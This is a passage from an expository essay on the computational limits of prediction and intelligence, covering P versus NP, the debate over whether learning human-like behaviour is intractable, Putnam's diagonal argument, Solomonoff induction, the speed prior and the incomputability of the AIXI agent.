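Intractability is therefore a more immediate limit on intelligence than non-computability. An agent can face an intractable problem that fits on a few sheets of paper, but non-computability arises only when a method has to work for questions of unlimited length.

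### Gödel's letter and P versus NP

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on what is computable and too little on the resources needed to compute it. One of his examples is what it means to know a prime. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The next prime after it is just as definite, and a program could find it, yet nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests that this is because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but nobody knows a method for the second that is provably as fast.

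Polynomial running time, such as n², is only a rough test of whether a method is efficient. A method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless, and an exponential method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be fast enough for most practical purposes. But such cases are rare, and the line between polynomial and exponential time has matched practical experience well.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. The problem is computable because a program can try every text up to that length, but with n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the program finished. Gödel asked whether there might be a much faster method, with a running time proportional to n or n². That would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", he wrote, because machines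 could then replace mathematicians in answering yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. If such a machine found no proof for a large enough n, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

If the n² in Gödel's question is replaced by any polynomial, the question becomes the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and the question is whether it contains all of NP. Finding a proof of limited length and the nurses' rota are both among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for either would give one for every NP problem.

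Many of the problems a halting oracle could solve have bounded versions in NP, such as finding a proof of at most a million symbols, or the shortest program that outputs some data within a billion steps. If P = NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, an ordinary computer could solve both. A halting oracle would then be better mainly when any proof or calculation that gives the answer is too long to be practical. For example, Goldbach's conjecture might be true but have no proof shorter than a trillion pages.

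Nearly all specialists expect P and NP to be different. The problem was still open in late November 2026, but AI had just proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had seen since the 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day that month (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The proofs concern the permanent of an n by n grid of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses n entries, one from each row and each column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. The better-known determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted, and it can be calculated quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that any method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial but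 more slowly than an exponential.

An ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. For example, it can inspect individual digits, and might find a shortcut that way. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that nobody knows whether ordinary programs can solve counting problems like the permanent in polynomial time.

### Tractable cognition

Aaronson applied the same reasoning to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. He noted that a finite lookup table could pass in conversations of up to 10²⁰ bits, so computability theory can't show that computers must fail. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, so a better argument for Penrose would have been that any program able to pass needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling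 evidence for this. Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find.

Cognitive scientists use tractability to test theories of the mind. Iris van Rooij has defended the tractable cognition thesis, which is that people's mental abilities are limited to functions that can be computed with realistic amounts of time and memory. Many theories credit people with abilities beyond this limit. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* considers the task of choosing a rational action, given a representation of the situation and a list of possible actions. In its general form, this task includes problems at least as hard as any in NP. If the thesis is right, a theory on which people always choose the best action can't be literally true. People might choose well only in certain kinds of situation, or settle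 for an action that is easier to find than the best one.

The thesis excludes far more theories than computability does, but it has to be applied with care because NP-hardness describes how the computation needed for the worst cases grows with their size. A person might only ever face small cases, or ones with helpful structure, such as rules that mention only two nurses.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

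In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues went further and claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. Their claim resembles Kalai's suggestion because they accept that a suitable program exists but argue that nobody could find it in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour. Each item is a pair consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program A that fits into her computer's memory. Her standard is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, she needs

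Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) can be as small as 1/n¹⁰⁰. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can do this, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies example strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this task is intractable under standard assumptions. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat guessing would show that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they were not. She would then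 have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

They concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that is impressive in casual use but wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, including patterns designed to be undetectable, like the output of a good cipher. Human behaviour is much more regular; for instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore be excellent at learning from human behaviour but useless on ciphers, and so fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind,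 which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is an easy task, because the proof never uses any fact about human beings. One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes arbitrarily difficult patterns. But the data would then normally include the person's written steps, which make the algorithm much easier to learn.

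The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, and the success of language models supports it. These models learn to predict the next word or part of a word in human writing from tens of thousands of possibilities, and they are right far more often than chance. If the theorem applied to human writing, they shouldn't be able to do even slightly better than guessing on long passages. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that restates the claim, predicts that the sun will die before anyone builds human-level AI by machine learning, but it doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection.

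Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by whether they imply that human-level language is non-computable, intractable or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. Many of these doubts are about learning, even when they sound like claims about what machines can do in principle. He thinks people who consider the mind physical should hesitate to combine P ≠ NP with the view that producing human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak, so if producing human-level language is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened.

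This argument is inconclusive because intractability describes how the computation needed grows as problems get larger without limit, and evolution had to produce only a few kinds of brain of limited size. Unlike Dr Ingenia, evolution also didn't work from a collection of recorded human behaviour. Children are a closer comparison. They learn to behave like the people around them within about twenty years, from far less data than she has, but their brains start out prepared by evolution for the task. A proof that engineers can't do the same would have to show that no starting point they could find is good enough, and neither the theorem nor the later article addresses this.

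## Why no computable method can predict every computable pattern

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues applies to learning methods that have to be fast. Another limit applies to every learning program, even one with unlimited time, and even when the task is simply to predict the next bit of a sequence.

A predictor receives 0s and 1s one at a time. Before each bit arrives, it outputs the probability that the bit will be 1. Anything a computer can store, such as temperatures or text, can be encoded this way. The predictor learns a sequence if the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. A sequence is computable if some program prints it without end.

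### Putnam's two demands

In 1963 Hilary Putnam used this task to criticise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula to measure how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap to be designing a "universal learning machine". He made two demands of such a machine:

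1. It learns every computable sequence.
2. It is computable.

Putnam required that a method eventually discover any computable pattern, because he thought scientists' actual methods would do so. He also required that the method be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. He then proved that no method meets both requirements.

For any predictor that is a program, a second program can produce a sequence that the predictor does not learn. The second program runs the predictor on the bits so far. If the predictor gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, the next bit is 1. Otherwise the next bit is 0. The second program repeats this for ever, adding one bit each time. The sequence is computable because a program prints it, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first demand.

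This assumes that the predictor outputs exact fractions. If it can only approximate its probabilities, though to any desired accuracy, the second program may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2. But it can always find a bit with a probability below 0.6, which is enough for the proof.

A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes a good test case. After n bits, k of them 1s, it gives 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Putnam's construction begins like this:

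| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The bits alternate forever, but Laplace's rule never detects the pattern because it only counts 1s. A programmer could improve the predictor by dividing its initial probability equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010…. The improved predictor learns that sequence, but the construction now produces a different one. The predictor gives the first bit a 3/4 chance of being 1, so the construction makes it 0. This refutes the new hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The sequence continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the improved predictor never learns it.

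A person would soon spot both patterns, but this does not show that people can do more than programs. As with Lucas's argument, outdoing each simple predictor in turn is different from outdoing them all. If Alice's predictions follow a program, the construction gives a computable sequence she would never learn to predict. Producing it would require simulating Alice, so she is unlikely to encounter it.

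### Where hypotheses come from

Putnam thought science escapes his proof because it relies on theories that people propose. He described a method that keeps a list of proposed hypotheses and always predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If the true pattern is ever on the list, only finitely many wrong hypotheses come before it. Each of those eventually fails to fit the data, and the method settles on the true pattern.

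Sterkenburg replies that the method uses the list as an oracle. The method learns every computable sequence only if the list contains all of them, and Turing showed that no program can produce such a list. So either some patterns are missing or the people proposing hypotheses are doing something non-computable. Putnam gave no evidence that scientists do this, and a complete list would help Carnap's kind of formula just as much.

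A program that uses the first hypothesis that fits is also limited. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* surveys classes of computable sequences in which no such program can learn to predict every sequence, although other programs can. Programs that spread probability over many possibilities do better. Whenever some program can learn to predict every sequence in a class, one of these programs can too, but it may never become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it receives.

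### A guarantee for mixtures

Suppose each hypothesis μᵢ gives every finite string x a probability μᵢ(x), which is the chance that the data begin with x. We can combine the hypotheses by giving each a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to at most 1. The resulting mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

After the string x, the mixture assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. Hypotheses that have predicted well so far have more influence on this ratio.

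Log loss is a common way to score predictors. If a predictor gave the actual bit probability q, its loss on that bit is −log₂ q. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 1 when q is 1/2, and about 10 when q is 1/1000. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the total loss of μᵢ on x is −log₂ μᵢ(x).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that a mixture never does much worse than any of its hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each term:

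ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. This extra loss is called regret. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1024, the regret against it never exceeds 10 bits, no matter how long the sequence is or what produced it. If that hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its loss is 0, so the mixture can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

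There are only countably many computable hypotheses, so a mixture can include them all, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture learns every computable sequence because its total loss on each one is finite. Putnam's proof implies that the mixture is not computable. The obstacle is again listing the hypotheses, because no program can list every program that keeps producing output while leaving out every program that stops.

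### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed several universal methods of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin later gave them a rigorous form. The best-known version keeps the programs that stall. Imagine a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and can never erase what it has printed. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the formula, which in words is

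M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program in the sum ends with the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing x, so the sum doesn't also count longer versions of the same program. Under Solomonoff induction, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

For example, suppose a 20-bit program prints 1s forever. After a thousand 1s, it contributes 2⁻²⁰ to M. A program that prints a thousand 1s and then a 0 must also contain the number 1,000, which takes about ten more bits, so it contributes about 2⁻³⁰. Solomonoff induction therefore gives odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 that the next bit is another 1.

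M is also a mixture, but its hypotheses only have to be semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. Under some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to less than the probability of x, because a program might print x and then stall. Including these defective hypotheses lets a program list the whole class by going through all programs without checking which ones stall. The mixture then belongs to the class itself. Putnam's construction does not rule this out, because it has to reverse a definite answer, and a stalled program never gives one.

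The regret bound also applies to M, so if a program of 100 bits prints the data, M's total loss is at most 100 bits, even over a billion bits of data. Solomonoff induction also works when the data come from a random process with computable probabilities. Leike and Hutter cite a result that if someone who knows those probabilities makes E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes only about E plus a multiple of √E errors.

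### Predictions that are never final

M is semicomputable because, as with Chaitin's Ω, a program can run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of their contributions, which never falls. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the totals so far are 1/8 for x1 and 1/4 for x, so the probability of a 1 is 1/2. If the search then finds a program that prints x0 and contributes 1/8, the probability falls to 1/3. If it next finds one that prints x1 and contributes 1/8, the probability returns to 1/2. The ratio still converges, so the predictions are limit computable.

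Leike and Hutter proved that Solomonoff induction's predictions are not semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. It could try longer and longer strings of 1s until its approximation showed that the probability of another 1 was above 1/2, which must happen because Solomonoff induction learns the sequence 1111…. It could then add a 0 and repeat the search by adding 1s after it. Continuing forever gives a computable sequence in which infinitely many 0s appear where the predictor expects a 1. Each of these 0s adds more than one bit of loss, but the regret bound allows only a finite total, so no such program exists.

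Anyone using Solomonoff induction would therefore have to decide when to stop calculating. Suppose Alice has to bet on tomorrow's bit by midnight. She can run the approximation until then and use the latest value, but she can't tell how far it is from the true one. If a program decides when she stops each day, she is following a computable method, and there is some computable sequence she will fail to predict. If no program could make those decisions, Alice herself is adding something non-computable to the method. Sterkenburg concludes that being able to approximate the predictions does not make them attainable.

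### The same argument with a halting oracle

An agent with a halting oracle could find M(x) to any accuracy without having to guess when to stop. It could write a program that adds up the contributions to M(x) and halts if the total exceeds, for example, 0.3, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. Repeating this with other thresholds would narrow down the value of M(x). Dividing two values of M found this way would give the prediction, so the agent could carry out Solomonoff induction and learn every computable sequence.

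But Putnam's construction also works if both the predictor and the program that contradicts it have a halting oracle. The program runs the predictor's method on the bits so far, outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability (or 1 if they are equally likely), and repeats. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence. Since the predictor learns every computable sequence, this one is not computable, but a program with a halting oracle can print it.

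A stronger oracle, which decides whether programs with a halting oracle halt, would let the agent learn this sequence too. The agent would then fail on a sequence made with the stronger oracle.

| What the predictor has | What it can learn | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| No oracle | Some classes of computable sequences, but never all computable sequences | A computable sequence |
| A halting oracle | Every computable sequence | A sequence that a program with a halting oracle prints |
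| An oracle for programs with halting oracles | Every sequence that a program with a halting oracle prints | A sequence that a program with the stronger oracle prints |

Sterkenburg points out that the argument works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A hypercomputer could predict more than an ordinary program can, but it would still have the same kind of limit. Anyone with a copy of a predictor and the same computing power can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. If this limit meant that programs can't be truly intelligent, no hypercomputer could be either.

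### Is Solomonoff induction a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for prediction even though no computer can calculate it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues from the Church–Turing thesis that computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. That claim depends on something closer to the bold physical thesis than to the original Church–Turing thesis.

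The regret bound supports a better defence, because it holds on every sequence, even one that no program could produce. Whatever the world is like, Solomonoff induction does almost as well as any predictor that people could build. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction succeeds if any method does. But people could not build Solomonoff induction itself. If we count limit computable predictors as methods, Solomonoff induction qualifies but is no longer the best, because it fails on some limit computable sequence that another limit computable predictor predicts perfectly. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction.

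Every computable approximation of Solomonoff induction fails to learn some computable sequence. Defenders can reply that an ideal is useful if people can approach it, and Leike and Hutter require this of any ideal model, saying it must be at least limit computable. One can approximate Solomonoff induction by running programs up to a certain length for a limited time, then raising both limits as computers improve. But the approximation is still computable at every stage, so it never gains the ability to learn every computable sequence, which made the ideal attractive.

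The ideal also depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose a machine prints a thousand 1s and then endless 0s whenever a program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine runs the remaining bits normally. This machine is still universal, but it gives the sequence of a thousand 1s followed by 0s a weight of 1/2, while the 20-bit program for endless 1s now takes 21 bits and has a weight of 2⁻²¹. After a thousand 1s, a predictor based on this machine gives odds of about a million to one that the next bit is 0.

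Solomonoff predictors based on different machines almost certainly come to agree, given enough data from any computable source. Defenders usually appeal to this agreement to answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary. They answer the objection that the predictors aren't computable by recommending computable approximations. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued in 2023 that defenders can't give both answers, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

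The two simple predictors from Putnam's construction show how this can happen. On the sequence 101010…, Laplace's rule keeps giving each next bit a probability close to 1/2, while the improved version comes to give it a probability close to 1, so the two never agree even though they have the same data. Both count as approximations of Solomonoff induction, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor does if we choose the universal machine and the limits to suit it.

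Neth's dilemma seems to refute the claim that Solomonoff induction gives scientists or engineers a neutral starting point. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Every real learning method favours some patterns over others, and he thinks it is more useful to ask which patterns a method favours and whether they suit the data. The regret bound is still useful for this. It also applies to an equally weighted mixture of 1,024 ordinary programs, which never does more than 10 bits worse than the best of them.

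Sterkenburg takes the same view of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method. They saw this as similar to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant, but as evidence that networks have a particular bias that matches much real data, rather than a universal one.

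### The speed prior

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable substitute, the speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied his version and introduced a simpler one:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as making it one bit longer. Schmidhuber's version penalises length more heavily, with roughly 2^(−2 × length of p) in place of 2^(−length of p).

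Dividing by the running time makes the sum computable. Programs that take more than a million steps can together add at most a millionth to the total. Very long programs also add little, because reading them takes many steps. A computer can therefore stop after a finite search with a known limit on the remaining error, which is impossible with M.

The price is a weaker guarantee. If a program p prints the data, its term in the sum limits the total loss to

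length of p + log₂ t(p, x).

If p takes a million cubed steps to print a million bits, the second term is about 60 bits, so the predictor still learns the pattern quickly. But if p needs 2ⁿ steps to print n bits, the second term is n, and tossing a coin would give the same total loss. The speed prior therefore has no useful guarantee for patterns that take exponential time to produce. Because the speed prior is computable, Putnam's construction also gives a specific sequence that it never learns.

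The speed prior is not practical either. Filan and colleagues established the following results for the two versions.

| | Schmidhuber's version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to calculate, in general | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
| Time to calculate on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | At most exponential |
| Errors in n bits of such a sequence | At most a multiple of log n | At most a multiple of log n |
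| Extra loss on random data with probabilities that are easy to estimate | No useful bound known in 2016 | At most about √(n log n) |

Neither version is computable in polynomial time in general. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time program could calculate the predictions, another could print a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor would then get all of the first n bits wrong, although it should make only about log n errors on such a sequence.

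The speed prior also assumes more about the world than Solomonoff's prior does. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber notes that Solomonoff required only the probabilities of the data to be computable, so the data could still come from chance. Schmidhuber instead postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. A long record of coin tosses has no short description, so even the fastest program for it must read about as many bits as it prints. If the world contains much real randomness, the postulate gives long records of it far too little probability.

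## AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what happens next. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with planning to define AIXI, an agent that learns about an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter (2003) pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driving problem is hard even to state exactly. He suggested AIXI as a mathematical definition of the AI problem as a whole.

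### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, the agent takes an action a, and its environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, as in Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every series of percepts, depending on the agent's actions, and has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν. The weighted sum of all the hypotheses is a mixture, ξ. Rewards at step t count in proportion to a discount γₜ, and the discounts have a finite sum, so even an endless stream of rewards has a finite value. The value of a history at step t is

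V(h) = the maximum over a of the sum over e of ξ(e | h, a) × (γₜ r + V(hae)),

where ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability for percept e after history h and action a, and hae is the history with a and e added. In words, AIXI considers every percept that might follow each action, adds the discounted reward to the value of the resulting situation, and averages these totals using the probabilities from ξ. It then takes an action with the highest average. V appears on both sides because the value of the next situation depends on the best action there.

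Suppose an agent can press button A or button B, and knows that A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. It assigns weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that B never gives a reward, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that B always gives 1. With ten presses left and no discounting, pressing A every time earns 5. Trying B first earns 10 if B gives rewards and 4.5 if it doesn't, because the agent can then switch to A. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so the agent should try B. With three presses left, trying B earns 1.4 on average and pressing A every time earns 1.5, so it should press A.

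AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploring. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights. The Legg–Hutter measure turns this weighted average into a score. Other agents can do better in particular environments. In the example with three presses left, the agent never finds out whether B would have given a reward.

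### An environment that pays only for departures

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. Suppose some program computed AIXI's policy, π. Another program could then run an environment μ with two rules:

- While every action so far is the one π would choose, the reward is 0.
- Once the agent has departed from π, the reward is 1 at every step for ever.

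Since μ is computable, it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has a positive weight w. If its shortest description is 500 bits long, w is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. When AIXI acts in μ, it follows π and always receives 0. The contradiction then comes in three steps:

1. AIXI comes to expect the zeros to continue. The mixture gives any number of zeros in a row a probability of at least w, so the regret bound for mixtures prevents it from expecting something else indefinitely. As a share of the maximum reward still available, the value of following π approaches 0 and eventually falls below w.
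2. μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the mixture is still at least w. Under μ, a departure would earn the maximum from then on. The expected share from departing is therefore at least w.
3. Departing is now better than following π. But AIXI always takes an action with the highest value, so π is not AIXI's policy after all.

This is Putnam's construction with rewards added, and a version of the environment exists for every agent that follows a deterministic program. With two buttons, either "always press A" or "always press B" differs from the agent's first action and earns the maximum, while the agent earns nothing. The same would be true of a person whose actions followed such a program.

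The theorem also covers agents with a limited lifetime, in the sense that no single program gives AIXI's actions for every lifetime. Leike and Hutter treat the lifetime as an input because AIXI's policy for a fixed lifetime, such as exactly a million steps, fits in a finite table and is therefore computable.

### Ties between actions

With a halting oracle, an agent could calculate Solomonoff's predictions to any accuracy. Choosing AIXI's actions can be harder, partly because two actions may be equally good. In the button example, this happens with exactly four presses left, when trying B and staying with A are both worth 2.

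The agent loses nothing by choosing either button, but a program may be unable to work out which one the agent's policy selects. The program can only produce estimates that converge to the true values, with no indication of how close they are. If A is better, its estimate eventually moves ahead and stays there. If the two are equal, the lead may switch between A and B forever. A rule like "press A in a tie" doesn't help, because the program cannot determine whether there is a tie.

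Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe an environment in which determining whether two actions tie requires solving a problem that even a halting oracle cannot solve. In one version, the agent sees the number of a program p. Action B gives a reward of 1 forever. Action A picks an input at random and gives a reward of 1 forever if p halts on that input, but if p doesn't halt, the agent receives no more percepts. A is therefore as good as B if p halts on every input, and worse otherwise. An agent that prefers A in ties will choose A if p halts on every input and B if it doesn't.

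The difficulty disappears if an action only has to be within some small margin ε of the best. A program can keep its current choice and switch only when another action's estimate is more than ε/2 higher. Once the estimates are close to the true values, every switch improves the true value by at least a fixed amount, so the program soon stops switching. If the margins shrink from step to step, the total loss over the agent's life stays small.

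### Histories that come to an end

The other difficulty comes from hypotheses that stall. AIXI's mixture includes them, as Solomonoff's prior does, so ξ always assigns some probability to no further percept arriving.

Hutter originally defined value for an unlimited lifetime as the iterative value, which adds up the rewards in all histories of m steps, weighted by their probabilities, and then lets m grow without limit. A history that ends after five steps is left out of the sum for every larger m, along with its rewards. Leike and Hutter show the problem with an environment that offers two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. The iterative value of A is 0, so the agent takes B, although A gives a hundred times as much reward.

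The recursive value, given by the formula for V above, avoids this by weighting each reward by the probability that the agent receives it. It is also easier to compute. As a program computes further ahead, the recursive total never falls, because no reward is negative, but the iterative total can fall when histories that contributed to it end. Computing the iterative value therefore requires knowing which histories continue forever, which resembles Turing's original problem of determining which machines print forever.

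Combining the two remedies gives, for every universal machine, a limit-computable agent whose recursive value is always within ε of AIXI's. A program with a halting oracle could run this agent.

### Where each version stands

The table combines Leike and Hutter's results from 2015 and 2017. A program with a halting oracle can compute anything at level Δ₂, and each higher level needs a stronger oracle.

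| Version | Exactly best actions | Near-best actions | For some universal machines, at least as hard as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₁ (computable) | – |
| AIXI with recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ | The halting problem |
| AIXI with iterative value, limited lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ | The halting problem |
| AIXI with iterative value, unlimited lifetime | Δ₄ | Δ₃ | Whether a program halts on every input |

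The levels in the middle columns are upper limits that hold for every universal machine. The last column depends on specially designed machines. For example, Leike and Hutter gave half of the weight to an environment that shows the agent the number of a program. One action then gives a reward of 0.5 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The rest of the mixture has too little weight to change the agent's decision, so even an agent with a margin of 1/9 takes the second action exactly when the program halts.

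Nobody has shown that near-optimal AIXI is this hard to compute on every universal machine. The environment that rewards departures isn't enough to prove this, because it guarantees a gain of only w, which may be smaller than the shortfall from optimal that the agent is allowed.

Both papers state in their abstracts that AIXI "is not limit computable". The proof applies to the iterative value with an unlimited lifetime, on a specially designed machine. With the recursive value, exact AIXI is no higher than Δ₃ and can be as hard as the halting problem, which is limit computable. Whether this version of AIXI is limit computable may depend on how often it faces a tie. If ties occur only finitely often on some machine, a table could list the action to take in each case, and the rest of the policy would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter left a similar question about ties open for the iterative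 version.

### Does an ideal have to be limit computable?

In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that a model beyond limit computation "would be useless to guide practical research" because no program even approaches it.

But being able to approach an ideal helps engineers less than it seems to, because an agent usually has to act by a deadline, as Alice does with her midnight bet. If a program sets the deadline, there is an environment in which the agent never earns any reward. On the specially designed machine, a near-optimal agent with a deadline would have to guess whether programs halt, and would sometimes guess wrong.

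The requirement may also exclude exact AIXI because of ties between actions, which make no practical difference since tied actions earn the same expected reward. An ideal can also be useful without being the limit of anything engineers build. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues described an agent that, like AIXI, weighed hypotheses and looked ahead, but used a restricted class of hypotheses and random sampling. It learned several simple games, including a version of Pac-Man. More computing time would not turn it into AIXI, because its hypotheses leave out most computable environments.

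*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) identifies a more important gap in AIXI, whose ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation. AIXI therefore offers no guidance on whether another hour of calculation is worth the delay, or which results to keep for later. Every real agent has to make such choices, and limit computability does not help with them.

### When the environment contains another AIXI

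A Bayesian agent like AIXI is guaranteed to learn about its environment only if one of its hypotheses is true. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are AIXI agents, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other.

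Giving the agents a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) points out that the best predictor for hypotheses that use an ordinary oracle always needs a stronger one.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever and choose their best action given their beliefs about each other. They showed that if these beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

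Small classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains only strategies that cooperate up to some fixed round and defect from then on, switching earlier if another player defects. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But the class covers only one game and leaves out nearly all other strategies for playing it.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle as a way to build much larger classes. It answers questions about programs that toss coins and can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

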